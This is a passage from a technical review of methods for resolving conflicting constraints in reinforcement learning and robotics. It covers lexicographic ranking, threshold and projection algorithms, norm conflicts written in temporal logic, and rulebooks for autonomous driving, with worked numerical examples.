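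*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) avoids combining cost gradients in a shared policy update. The system learns from a fixed dataset, and for each constraint a separate network predicts how much future reward is compatible with the remaining budget. Another network weights and merges these predictions into one target, and the system chooses actions to match it. It handled new combinations of budgets better than earlier methods and chose actions with 37% less delay than comparable transformer-based systems. But the merging step always produces a target, even when the budgets are incompatible. If two equally confident networks predict rewards of 100 and 20 and get equal weight, the target is centred on 60, three times what the tighter budget is supposed to allow. The weights have to prevent this, and the formula does not show when budgets are incompatible.

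Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, merge the constraints earlier, by combining all the current violations into one number. They estimate future risk from that number and use projection to settle conflicts between reward and risk. With exact gradients and a small enough step, every update with such a conflict raises the reward and lowers the risk. They also prove that the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk in a limited number of updates. In an emergency braking task, the policy stayed feasible from every state tested and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average.

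The lowest achievable risk is zero only if the constraints are compatible. If they aren't, the merging formula determines the compromise. For two violations v₁ and v₂ it is

H = (1/ϑ) log(1 + exp(ϑv₁) + exp(ϑv₂)) − (1/ϑ) log 3

where a larger ϑ puts more emphasis on the worst violation. Applied to the patrol robot's shortfalls with both minimums at 0.6 and ϑ = 10, H is 0.076 if each rule falls short by 0.1, and 0.114 if one rule takes the whole shortfall of 0.2. The formula prefers the even split for every positive ϑ. A designer who thinks that zone 1 matters far more than zone 2 would have to build that priority in separately.

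## Ranking constraints instead of enforcing them simultaneously

A designer who thinks zone 1 matters far more than zone 2 can express this directly by ranking the rules. Lexicographic optimisation then considers a lower-ranked objective only when choosing among policies that tie on every higher-ranked one, just as alphabetical order considers the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

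### Ranked objectives and thresholds

Write J₁(π) to Jₘ(π) for the expected totals of m objectives, with the most important first. Let Π₀ be the set of all policies, and define each further set from the one before:

Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ with the highest value of Jᵢ

The candidates for each problem are the solutions of the previous one, and any policy in the last set, Πₘ, is lexicographically optimal. In a finite process, some policy is always best among those that remain, so no set is empty and a ranking yields a policy even when the rules conflict.

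Taken literally, this definition suits the patrol badly. If the first objective is time in zone 1, only (0, 1, 0) remains after the first step, so zone 2 and the reward never affect the choice. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998. Every objective Jᵢ except the last has a threshold τᵢ and is replaced by min(Jᵢ, τᵢ), so increases beyond the threshold don't affect the ranking.

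With both patrol minimums at 0.6 and the order rule 1, rule 2, reward, the steps are:

1. Maximise min(p1, 0.6). Every policy with p1 of at least 0.6 survives.
2. Among those, maximise min(p2, 0.6). Only (0, 0.6, 0.4) survives.
3. Maximise p0. Only one policy is left, so the reward has no influence.

Swapping the two rules gives (0, 0.4, 0.6). The total shortfall is 0.2 either way, and the order determines which zone bears it.

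When all the rules can be met together, their order doesn't matter. With minimums of 0.3, both orders give (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the ordinary CMDP solution. Tercan and Prabhu therefore describe a ranking as a series of CMDPs. The designer looks for the largest k for which the top k rules can all be met together, either by adding one rule at a time or by binary search, which needs about five feasibility tests for 20 rules. They note that a learning system, as usual, has trouble telling an impossible subproblem from one that is slow to solve.

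Rules below the first unmet one usually have no influence. Suppose a third rule requires p0 to be at least 0.3. The policy (0.4, 0.6, 0) would meet rules 1 and 3, but the ranking still gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), which meets only rule 1. A designer who would rather abandon rule 2 when it cannot be met needs a different criterion, such as minimizing the number of broken rules.

A designer can set a slack instead of a threshold. The slack is the loss they will accept relative to the best achievable value. Tercan and Prabhu contrast arriving "in 30 minutes" with arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. In the patrol, a slack of 0.4 on zone 1 has the same effect as a minimum of 0.6, but only because the best possible share is known to be 1.

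### Ranking by filtering actions

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives two families of learning algorithms for strict rankings without thresholds. The first learns an action value Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective, which estimates the total for that objective after taking action a in state s. To choose an action, the agent keeps the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of the best. From these it keeps the ones whose Q₂ is within τ of the best remaining value, and so on down the ranking. It then picks at random from the remaining actions, except that it occasionally picks at random from all actions in order to explore.

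The update for each Qᵢ resembles ordinary Q-learning, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. Here the agent considers only next actions that pass the filters of all higher-ranked objectives.

The tolerance is necessary because learned values are never exact. If two actions are truly equal on the first objective but their estimates differ by 0.001, a filter with no tolerance keeps only one of them, and the second objective has no effect on the choice. If the tolerance is too large, the filter treats a real difference in safety as a tie.

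Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either every discount factor is below 1 or every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed while the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
- The tolerance is above zero and below the smallest gap between the values of two actions.

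As printed, the last condition also covers tied actions, whose gap is zero, so no tolerance could satisfy it. It must mean the smallest non-zero gap, since lower-priority objectives matter only when actions tie. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot know this gap in advance.

They prove a weaker guarantee for any tolerance. In the limit, the policy falls short of a lexicographically optimal one by at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the top two objectives. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1. They also show that the guarantee cannot extend to the third objective without further assumptions, because a slightly suboptimal action that passes the first filter can have any value on that objective. With five ranked rules and a reward, four of the six objectives therefore have no guarantee.

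Filtering also cannot produce the divided patrol, with its shares of 0.6 and 0.4, at any tolerance. The first objective gives a reward of 1 for each step in zone 1 and 0 for each step elsewhere, so a tolerance below 1 leaves only zone 1. With a tolerance of 1 or more, the filters remove nothing and the robot picks its zone at random.

### Ranking with policy gradients

The second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. Suppose training has already reached the values k₁ to kᵢ₋₁ on the higher objectives. For objective i, the learner then solves

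maximise Jᵢ subject to Jⱼ ≥ kⱼ − τ for every j < i

with one Lagrange multiplier per constraint. The limits come from what the policy has already achieved, so they cannot conflict with one another. The tolerance τ gives the problem the strict feasibility that Lagrangian methods need, and it shrinks towards zero during training.

Solving these problems one after another would be slow, so Skalse and colleagues solve them simultaneously at different learning rates. Higher-ranked objectives have larger learning rates, so each objective effectively converges before those ranked below it change much. They prove that the method inherits the guarantees of the single-objective algorithm it builds on. A version based on A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, converges to a local lexicographic optimum under conditions that include a finite process and a linear critic. A version based on PPO converges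 to a global lexicographic optimum, up to an error that vanishes as its two-layer networks become infinitely wide.

In tests on random processes with 256 or 512 states and four actions, the learning time of both families grew more slowly than the number of objectives. Learning time here means how long the average reward took to settle, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agents did on their low-ranked objectives.

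### Comparison with methods that use budgets

Skalse and colleagues also compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on tasks with one reward and one cost. The lexicographic agents minimised the cost first and then maximised the reward, while each constrained method needed a cost limit. For Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, the adaptive-weight method from the first section, the expected cost had to stay at or below 10 in a cart-balancing task, 5 in a grid with unsafe squares and 1 at a road intersection. AproPO had the same cost limits and a target range for the reward, such as 90 to 100 in the grid. For the third method, the cost had to stay under the limit with a probability of at least 0.95. Each algorithm ran ten times per task.

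On the cart, the action-filtering agent earned the most reward among the agents that learned to be safe. The two policy-gradient agents reduced the cost further than the others but earned less. In the grid, which moved the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, the policy-gradient agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. The action-filtering agent was the safest but earned no reward.

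That last result is expected from a ranking in which any reduction in risk outweighs any reward. The tolerance may also have contributed. In the grid it was 5% of the best action value, so where the best achievable cost is near zero, the tolerance is too, and noise in the cost estimates can determine which action is chosen.

At the intersection, all the algorithms caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that cannot improve its first objective at least improves its second. But a car's owner would probably prefer that it stay parked if it has learned nothing about avoiding collisions.

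### Why the Bellman equation fails with thresholds

Action-value methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. This works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there or what it plans to do later, but thresholds and slacks break this independence.

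Tercan and Prabhu show this with a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a hazard square between them. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the hazard, while the safe route takes four: right, up, up and left. The first objective is to reach the goal, which earns 1 on arrival, and the second is to avoid hazards. Both routes reach the goal, so the agent should take the safe one.

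Suppose the agent accepts any action within a slack δ of the best on the first objective. At the start, going up is worth γ and going right is worth γ³, so δ must be at least γ − γ³ to allow the detour. On the last square before the goal, moving left is worth 1, and bumping into the wall is worth γ because it wastes a step. Neither action touches a hazard, so only the slack can stop the agent from bumping into the wall forever, which requires δ to be below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, δ would have to be at least 0.0197 and also below 0.01. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than the values people normally use.

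Each action value assumes the agent will head straight for the goal from then on, but the agent can use its slack again at every later step. A fixed threshold also fails. If it is 1, only the final move reaches it, so until then the agent optimizes only for speed and crosses the hazard. If it is γ³, bumping into the wall is acceptable again.

Tercan and Prabhu tried to fix this by computing each value from the action the agent will actually take, but found that the values cycle. While the agent moves left on the last square, bumping into the wall appears to cause a delay of only one step, so that action becomes acceptable. Once the agent may choose it repeatedly, its value falls, it becomes unacceptable, and the cycle repeats.

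Adding the missing information to the state does work for a single threshold. Their example is a driver with a fixed budget for road tolls who wants to end the trip in the most enjoyable city. If the state includes the current city and the money left, an ordinary reward can express the whole problem. On arrival, the reward is the driver's enjoyment if the trip stayed within budget and a penalty proportional to the overspending if it didn't. With several ranked thresholds, the designer would still need to know which can be met together, and the number of states grows with every total the agent has to track.

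*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses the same technique for planning with known transition probabilities. Its top objective is to minimize the worst cost at any step, so the state includes the worst cost so far. The planner solves one objective at a time and keeps only the actions within ε of the best for the next one. The finite horizon limits the total loss, but a slack of 0.01 per step can still add up to a loss of 1 over 100 steps.

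### Projecting gradients in order of rank

Policy-gradient methods avoid the difficulty because they measure the totals of the policy the agent actually follows. Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm finds the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold and computes its gradient. It then adjusts the gradient so that a step along it should not harm any higher-ranked objective.

The simplest adjustment is to apply the projection from the last section only to the lower-ranked gradient. If rule 1 has gradient (0, 1) and rule 2 has gradient (1, −1), the projected step is (1, 0), which leaves rule 1 unchanged to a first approximation. But steps have a finite length, so if rule 1's objective curves downwards, a step along (1, 0) still lowers it. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the step to lie within an angle of 90° − Δ of each higher-ranked gradient. The directions allowed by each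 gradient form a cone. With Δ = 10°, the step becomes about (0.80, 0.14), which slightly improves rule 1. If no direction lies in all the cones, the algorithm stops.

This can be stricter than necessary. If the patrol robot spends 80% of its time in zone 1 when it turns to rule 2, the basic algorithm never reduces that share, so zone 2 can get at most 20%. An optional setting ignores any higher-ranked rule that currently exceeds its threshold, so the robot can give up the surplus time in zone 1 and approach (0, 0.6, 0.4).

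For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, each step raises the current objective without lowering any higher-priority one, until the algorithm can't find a sufficiently safe direction. As with gradient integration, the guarantee rarely covers neural networks. The experimental results were mixed. In a maze where avoiding hazards came first and speed second, seven out of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding hazards second, as in the counterexample, four out of ten did. In a third task, the agent had to find the right fruit in a tree with 32 leaves, where each fruit had six nutrient values. Threshold-based Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 both failed. Larger angles could work, but the results depended heavily on which angle was used.

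Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, go back to Δ = 0 and remove the thresholds, which they regard as too hard to set without prior knowledge. They follow the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective as closely as they can without lowering any higher-ranked objective. The resulting direction often doesn't improve the higher-ranked objectives, and sometimes the only solution is to leave the policy unchanged. So for each update they draw N at random and consider only the top N objectives. If that leaves no useful direction, they drop the lowest of these and try again.

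They tested the new method on a robot that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach two goals behind it, in that order of importance. Swapping the two goals in the ranking made the robot go round the other side of the obstacle. After a million training steps, the earlier projection algorithm was stuck on the third objective and Skalse and colleagues' PPO version still hit the obstacle. Without the random choice of N, the new method favoured the lower-ranked goal, because it had gathered most of its early experience near that goal.

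The method uses a special-purpose routine to find each direction. With one goal, the routine took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general solver. With 100 goals, both took about three seconds, so the routine loses its speed advantage when there are many goals.

Other recent work is more theoretical. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for lexicographic Markov decision processes. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies ranked objectives in bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly but its choices don't change any state.

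### Ranking compared with simultaneous budgets

Qiu and colleagues argue for ranking constraints because an unordered set becomes infeasible when the constraints conflict. Ranking avoids this, and Skalse and colleagues point out that it also removes the need to set a numerical budget. A designer who wants a robot to be as safe as possible may not know what level of safety is achievable, and a budget based on a wrong guess makes the problem either infeasible or needlessly lax.

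The drawback is that a ranking can put a tiny gain on a higher objective ahead of a huge loss on a lower one. In the maze, with γ = 0.99 and no slack, the direct route beats the safe one by 0.02 on the first objective, so the agent crosses the hazard and would do so even if the penalty there were a million. Thresholds help only if the agent can reach them. Suppose the top rule forbids all collisions, but random movements make a small risk unavoidable whenever the robot moves. The robot then can't meet the threshold, so it keeps reducing the risk however badly it does on the rules below, and it may never set off.

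Budgets are just as strict as a ranking while they are feasible, since a policy that slightly exceeds a limit is not allowed however much reward it would earn. But unlike a strict ranking, budgets have multipliers that show how much reward is lost to each limit, so a designer who finds that eliminating the last 0.1% of risk halves the reward can reconsider.

A ranking can also hide mistakes. If someone enters a patrol minimum of 6 instead of 0.6, a feasibility test on the budgets fails immediately, but a robot with ranked constraints spends all its time in that zone and reports no error. It therefore makes sense to test the budgets for joint feasibility first, even if a ranking will settle any conflict.

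A full ranking also requires people to agree on the order. Five rules have 120 possible orders, and people may have no view on some pairs, which is one reason to use partial rankings. I think a full ranking is easiest to defend when the top rules have thresholds that can be met and matter incomparably more than the rest, as avoiding a wall matters more than keeping a convenient distance.

### Two drones in a tunnel

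Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested a case of that kind in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Two simulated drones had to fly through a tunnel that admitted only one at a time and reach their goals quickly. They had two hard constraints. The more important was never to touch the walls, and the other was to stay more than 0.5 metres apart. They also had a soft constraint to stay within 0.8 metres of each other so that they could communicate, which was very hard to meet while one drone waited for the other to pass through.

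RESPO learns, for each hard constraint, the probability p(s) that even the safest policy will violate it from state s. With a single constraint, it gives weight 1 − p(s) to an ordinary Lagrangian of reward and cost and weight p(s) to reducing the cost alone, so it ignores the reward in states where a violation is certain.

For the drones, Ganai and colleagues nest one such formula inside another. With p₁ for the walls and p₂ for the minimum separation, the learner minimises

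p₁V₁ + (1 − p₁) [ λ₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + (1 − p₂)(λ₂V₂ + soft term − reward) ]

where V₁ and V₂ are the expected discounted costs of the two hard constraints, and the soft term is the usual multiplier times the excess over a limit. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.5, the reward keeps only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of its weight. When the walls are a serious danger, everything else shrinks in importance, including the separation rule.

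The RESPO drones reached their goals without touching a wall. They briefly came too close to each other while the upper drone made way for the lower one, and drifted too far apart while one waited. Three baselines added up all the constraints using learned multipliers, without ranking them. All three hit the wall and often broke the distance rules.

The baselines lacked both RESPO's probability estimates and its ranking, so the experiment can't show how much the ranking contributed. The ranking is also not strict. Where p₁ is near zero, the wall constraint relies on the multiplier λ₁, and a large enough reward could outweigh it.

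### Weights that reproduce a ranking

In a linear problem, a large enough finite multiplier always acts as a strict ranking. Suppose J₁ ranks above J₂ and the learner maximises WJ₁ + J₂. The maximum is reached at a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures, which has finitely many corners. Let g be the smallest gap in J₁ between a corner that is best on J₁ and one that isn't, and let D be the largest difference in J₂ between two corners. If W is greater than D/g, choosing a corner that isn't best on J₁ lowers WJ₁ by more than it can raise J₂.

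Weights can also reproduce a ranking with thresholds if they apply to the shortfalls. In the patrol with both minimums at 0.6, the objective to maximise is p0 − W₁e1 − W₂e2, where e1 and e2 are the shortfalls in zones 1 and 2. To get the ranked policy (0, 0.6, 0.4), moving time from zone 1 to zone 2 must lower the objective, which requires W₁ > W₂, and so must moving time from zone 2 to zone 0, which requires W₂ > 1. Setting W₁ = 3 and W₂ = 2 meets both conditions and gives that policy.

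These weights depend on details that don't affect the ranking. If the reward in zone 0 is 10 per step instead of 1, the same weights of 3 and 2 keep the robot in zone 0 all the time. If a sensor records only a tenth of the time spent in zone 1, W₁ has to be more than ten times W₂. A designer would have to recalculate the weights after every change to the rewards, the rules or the environment.

The necessary weights can also be enormous. Ganai and colleagues estimate that reducing cost takes priority over reward once the multiplier exceeds

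Rmax / [ (1 − γ) γᵀ H P ]

where Rmax is the highest reward per step, T is the length of a run, H is the smallest difference between two cost values and P is the smallest probability with which the sampled runs reach a state. The largest possible gain in reward is Rmax/(1 − γ), and the rest of the formula stands for the smallest reduction in cost. With Rmax = H = 1, γ = 0.99, P = 0.01 and runs of 100 steps, the multiplier must exceed about 27,000. For runs of 1,000 steps the figure is about 230 million. Even this is only a rough guide. Two policies that reach the same hazard with probabilities of 0.010 and 0.011 differ by less than the formula assumes, so the reward could still decide between them.

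In nonlinear problems, there may be no finite weight that reproduces the ranked solution. If J₁ = −x² and J₂ = x, ranking J₁ first gives x = 0. A weighted sum with weight W on J₁ is highest at x = 1/(2W), which approaches zero as W grows but stays above it for every finite W.

A weighted sum of the objectives can also fail when an agent must commit to one of a few outcomes. Tercan and Prabhu raise this problem for the fruit tree. Suppose three fruits have nutrient values (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), and the agent needs at least 0.4 of the first nutrient and then as much as possible of the second. The middle fruit is best under this ranking, but no weighted sum selects it, because one of the other two always scores higher. Maximising the second nutrient with a penalty on the shortfall in the first does select it if the penalty's weight is above 1.5. If the requirement applied only to the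 average over many runs, the agent could do better by randomising between the other two fruits, for an average of (0.4, 0.6).

A reward can even reverse the ranking it is meant to express. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a lexicographic reward for training a system that proposes scientific ideas. Its checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary items gets a reward equal to the number of primary items it meets. Any other idea gets a reward equal to the number of items it meets on the whole list, which gives the system more to learn from early in training. If each item scores 0 or 1, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7, while an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5. Counting each primary item five times and each secondary item once would give the intended order, because all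 four secondary items together would count for less than one primary item.

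## Conflicting rules written in logic

Every rule so far has limited an expected total, such as a share of time or a number of unsafe steps. Many everyday rules don't. An agent either follows or breaks "keep the rooms clean at all times" over a whole run, and whether it breaks "don't interrupt someone who is speaking" depends on the order of events. Logicians and roboticists call such rules norms, write them as formulas, and have developed several ways to settle conflicts between them.

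### Turning a formula into something to track

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) use the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They write the robot's norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, Fφ that it holds at some future step, Gφ that it holds at every step from now on, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. "Always keep the rooms clean" becomes G roomsClean.

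A cumulative cost would count the dirty steps, so ten would be worse than one. The formula G roomsClean is false after a single dirty step, and nothing the robot does later can make it true. Logic can also be less strict than a budget. In the patrol example, G F zone1 requires the robot to keep returning to zone 1 forever but sets no limit on the time between visits. The robot can satisfy this kind of formula for both zones while spending nearly all its time in zone 0, but it can't spend at least 0.6 of its time in each zone.

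A policy that depends only on the current state cannot account for whether the robot has already broken a norm. Standard software therefore converts the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state at each step according to which basic statements are true. The formula G roomsClean needs only two states, "clean so far" and "dirty at some point", and the automaton can never leave the second.

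The automaton also has pairs of sets of states, (Fin, Inf). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often. For G roomsClean, a run must stay in "clean so far" forever.

The product process tracks the robot's state s and the automaton's state q together, so a policy that depends on (s, q) takes into account as much of the past as the norm requires. The planner searches for groups of these pairs, called accepting end components, in which the robot can remain forever while satisfying the norm. A linear program then maximises the probability of reaching one.

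With several norms, a designer could join the formulas with "and" and maximize the probability of satisfying them all. If the norms conflict, the highest achievable probability may be zero. Every policy then achieves this maximum, so the method scores a careful robot the same as a reckless one.

### Norm conflicts and normative explosion

Kasenberg and Scheutz take their definition of a norm conflict from the philosopher Lou Goble. Two norms φ and ψ conflict when

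O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

where O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". In other words, both are obligatory but they cannot hold together, which is joint infeasibility for two rules.

In standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, one such conflict makes everything obligatory. The argument has three steps:

1. If φ and ψ are each obligatory, "φ and ψ" is obligatory.
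2. "φ and ψ" is impossible, and an impossible statement implies every statement γ.
3. Anything that an obligatory statement implies is also obligatory, so γ is obligatory.

When two orders conflict, the logic makes everything obligatory, a problem called normative explosion. A robot ordered both to vacuum a room and not to vacuum it would also have a duty to smash the windows. The logic defines an obligation as something true in every ideal world. No world can satisfy both orders, so there are no ideal worlds, and any statement is trivially true in all of them. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that every known way to block the explosion weakens a principle that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can". The tie at probability zero is much the same problem, since one conflict removes the guidance of all the other norms.

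*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) distinguishes three types of conflict between norms by how the behaviours they govern overlap. In a direct conflict, the norms concern the same behaviour. For example, "you must help cook on Monday" and "you cannot help cook in the morning" conflict on Monday morning. In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other, as with "you cannot cook vegetables" and "you must help cook vegetables". In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap only partly, as with "you must cook vegetables" and "you cannot help cook", which both cover helping to cook vegetables.

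Olson and colleagues argue that no intersecting conflict is genuine, and that many indirect ones aren't either. A prohibition covers every special case of the behaviour it forbids, but an obligation does not require every special case. For example, someone who must cook vegetables but is forbidden to help cook can cook them alone. They describe the legal principle that the more specific norm wins as a red herring, because there was no conflict to resolve in the cases where it seems to work.

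In the genuine conflicts, they give the later statement precedence. If "you must help cook vegetables" follows "you cannot cook vegetables", it creates an exception for helping, and other ways of cooking vegetables remain forbidden. In the reverse order, the prohibition cancels the duty completely.

The proofs concern what the statements imply, but a real agent may have fewer options than the statements allow. If the person can't cook alone, "you must cook vegetables" and "you cannot help cook" do conflict. As in the obstacle grid, detecting this conflict requires a model of the environment. Preferring the latest statement also ignores importance, so a recent request about tidiness could override an older rule about injuries.

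### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm temporarily, at a price. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer gives each norm a weight. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and not letting people be injured 40,000.
2. At each step, the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight.
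3. A single product process combines the robot's world with the automata for all the norms.
4. The violation cost of a run is the discounted sum of these payments, Σₜ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t).
5. The planner finds the accepting end components of the product process and computes the lowest expected violation cost within each. It then finds the cheapest way to reach them from everywhere else.

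After every step, the robot also revises its past choices about which norms to suspend, because a chance event may have broken a norm it had planned to keep. It picks the sequence of keep and suspend decisions that best fits what has happened so far. The method mainly narrows the allowed actions, so a separate algorithm can maximise reward among those that remain.

For a simple "always" norm, the method reduces to a cumulative cost with a fixed weight. The robot suspends G roomsClean at every dirty step and only then, so the violation cost is the norm's weight times the discounted number of dirty steps. The objections to fixed weights from earlier sections therefore apply. The automaton matters for norms that depend on the order of events.

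Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in four simulated scenarios with γ = 0.99. In the first, cleaning is the only norm, but the robot cannot always obey it, because the person makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each step and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, since a dead battery would force it to suspend the norm forever.

In the second scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes to clean it up.

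### Broken glass and the price of an injury

In the third scenario, there is broken glass in one room. It would damage the robot if vacuumed, and it injures the person each time they enter. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least

1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001

while vacuuming it immediately costs 200. The robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage.

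The weights set an exchange rate of 200 instances of damage to the robot per injury, so they don't rank people strictly above the robot. Suppose the glass is dangerous for only one step, because someone else is about to sweep it up, and the chance of injury in that step is p. Ignoring the glass has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000p, which is less than the 200 for damage whenever p is below about 0.5%. At p = 0.4% the expected penalty is 161, so the robot would leave the person at risk to protect itself. Under a strict ranking, it would protect the person however small the risk. A designer may well prefer an exchange rate to a strict ranking, but should choose the rate deliberately.

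In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person may be on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and with probability 0.8 they are still talking by then. Warning them and then leaving the glass there costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

The robot prefers this to vacuuming, so it interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. The 100 in this sum is the penalty for a permanently dirty room, and it depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.995, the penalty for the room alone would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum instead. Changing γ for purely technical reasons can therefore change how the robot resolves the conflict.

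### Discounted wrongs and the number of norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves doubt whether future wrongs should count for less than present ones. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an injury certain to happen 1,000 steps from now counts for only 1.7, less than leaving a room dirty for the next two steps.

Small risks that persist are a worse problem. Suppose the glass stays on the floor and the chance of injury is 1 in 50,000 at every step. Ignoring the glass forever costs 100 × (1 + 0.8) = 180, so the robot never removes it, even though someone will almost certainly get hurt eventually.

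The alternatives also have faults. Planning over a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted. A temporary violation, such as a single injury, has no effect on a long-run average cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that some hybrid might work but leave it to future research.

The other main limitation is computation, which grows exponentially with the number of norms. The product process needs a state for every combination of automaton states, and n norms give 2ⁿ versions of each physical action, so twenty norms give about a million. Extra budgets add little work to a linear program, so it makes sense to write simple "always" rules as costs and use automata only for rules that need memory. The method also requires known transition probabilities.

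### Rulebooks with unranked pairs

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority relation that may leave some pairs unranked. This is less demanding than using weights, which set an exchange rate for every pair of rules, or a full ranking, which orders every pair.

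Each rule assigns a violation score of zero or more to every possible course of events. Censi and colleagues design the scores for cases where the car has to break the rule. If a speed limit scored 1 for any violation, a car that had to speed briefly would have no reason to slow down again. They suggest instead scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess, and scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The framework has no concept of infeasibility, because the car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

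One trajectory x is at least as good as another, y, if for every rule on which x scores worse there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better. For example, a car approaching an obstacle might have four possible paths, with these scores:

| Path | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 |

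A fourth rule favours short paths, and the paths get longer from a to d. The blockage rule ranks highest and path length lowest, while lane keeping and clearance are unranked relative to each other. Path b is better than a because avoiding the blockage matters more than the extra length. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Neither b nor c is better than the other, since both avoid the blockage and each does worse on one of the two unranked rules. If the designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, b becomes the best path, and if the designer ranks clearance higher, c does.

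Suppose the patrol robot has a minimum of 0.6 for each of two zones, each scored by its shortfall, and the reward is ranked below both. If the two minimums are unranked, the rulebook leaves only the policies from (0, 0.6, 0.4) to (0, 0.4, 0.6). These are the policies with the smallest total shortfall, but the rulebook identifies them without anyone having to decide how a shortfall in one zone compares with a shortfall in the other. The engineers still have to add a way to choose among these policies before the robot can act, because the rulebook doesn't provide one.

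Censi and colleagues allow three changes to a rulebook: ranking a pair of rules that was unranked, merging rules of equal rank into a single score, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these reverses an existing preference. Regulators could therefore fix the most important rules and leave manufacturers to complete the rulebook. However, a new rule inserted higher up can reverse earlier preferences.

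In one planning experiment, the ranking of collision rules determined which of two vehicles a car hit. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when it suddenly detects the vehicles about 12 metres away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared and needs about 12.9 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If collisions that are its own fault rank above other collisions, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle travelling the wrong way, which avoids fault but makes the crash faster. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should come from public debate and regulation rather than from engineers.

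nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

### Relaxing the least important rules first

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that finds trajectories using a rulebook, which on its own only compares them. For any two rules, either one outranks the other or they are equally important, so the rules form classes O₁ to O_N, with O₁ the least important. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes O₁, then O₂ alone, then O₁ and O₂ together, then O₃ alone, and so on until it finds a solution. It never relaxes the car's physical limits.

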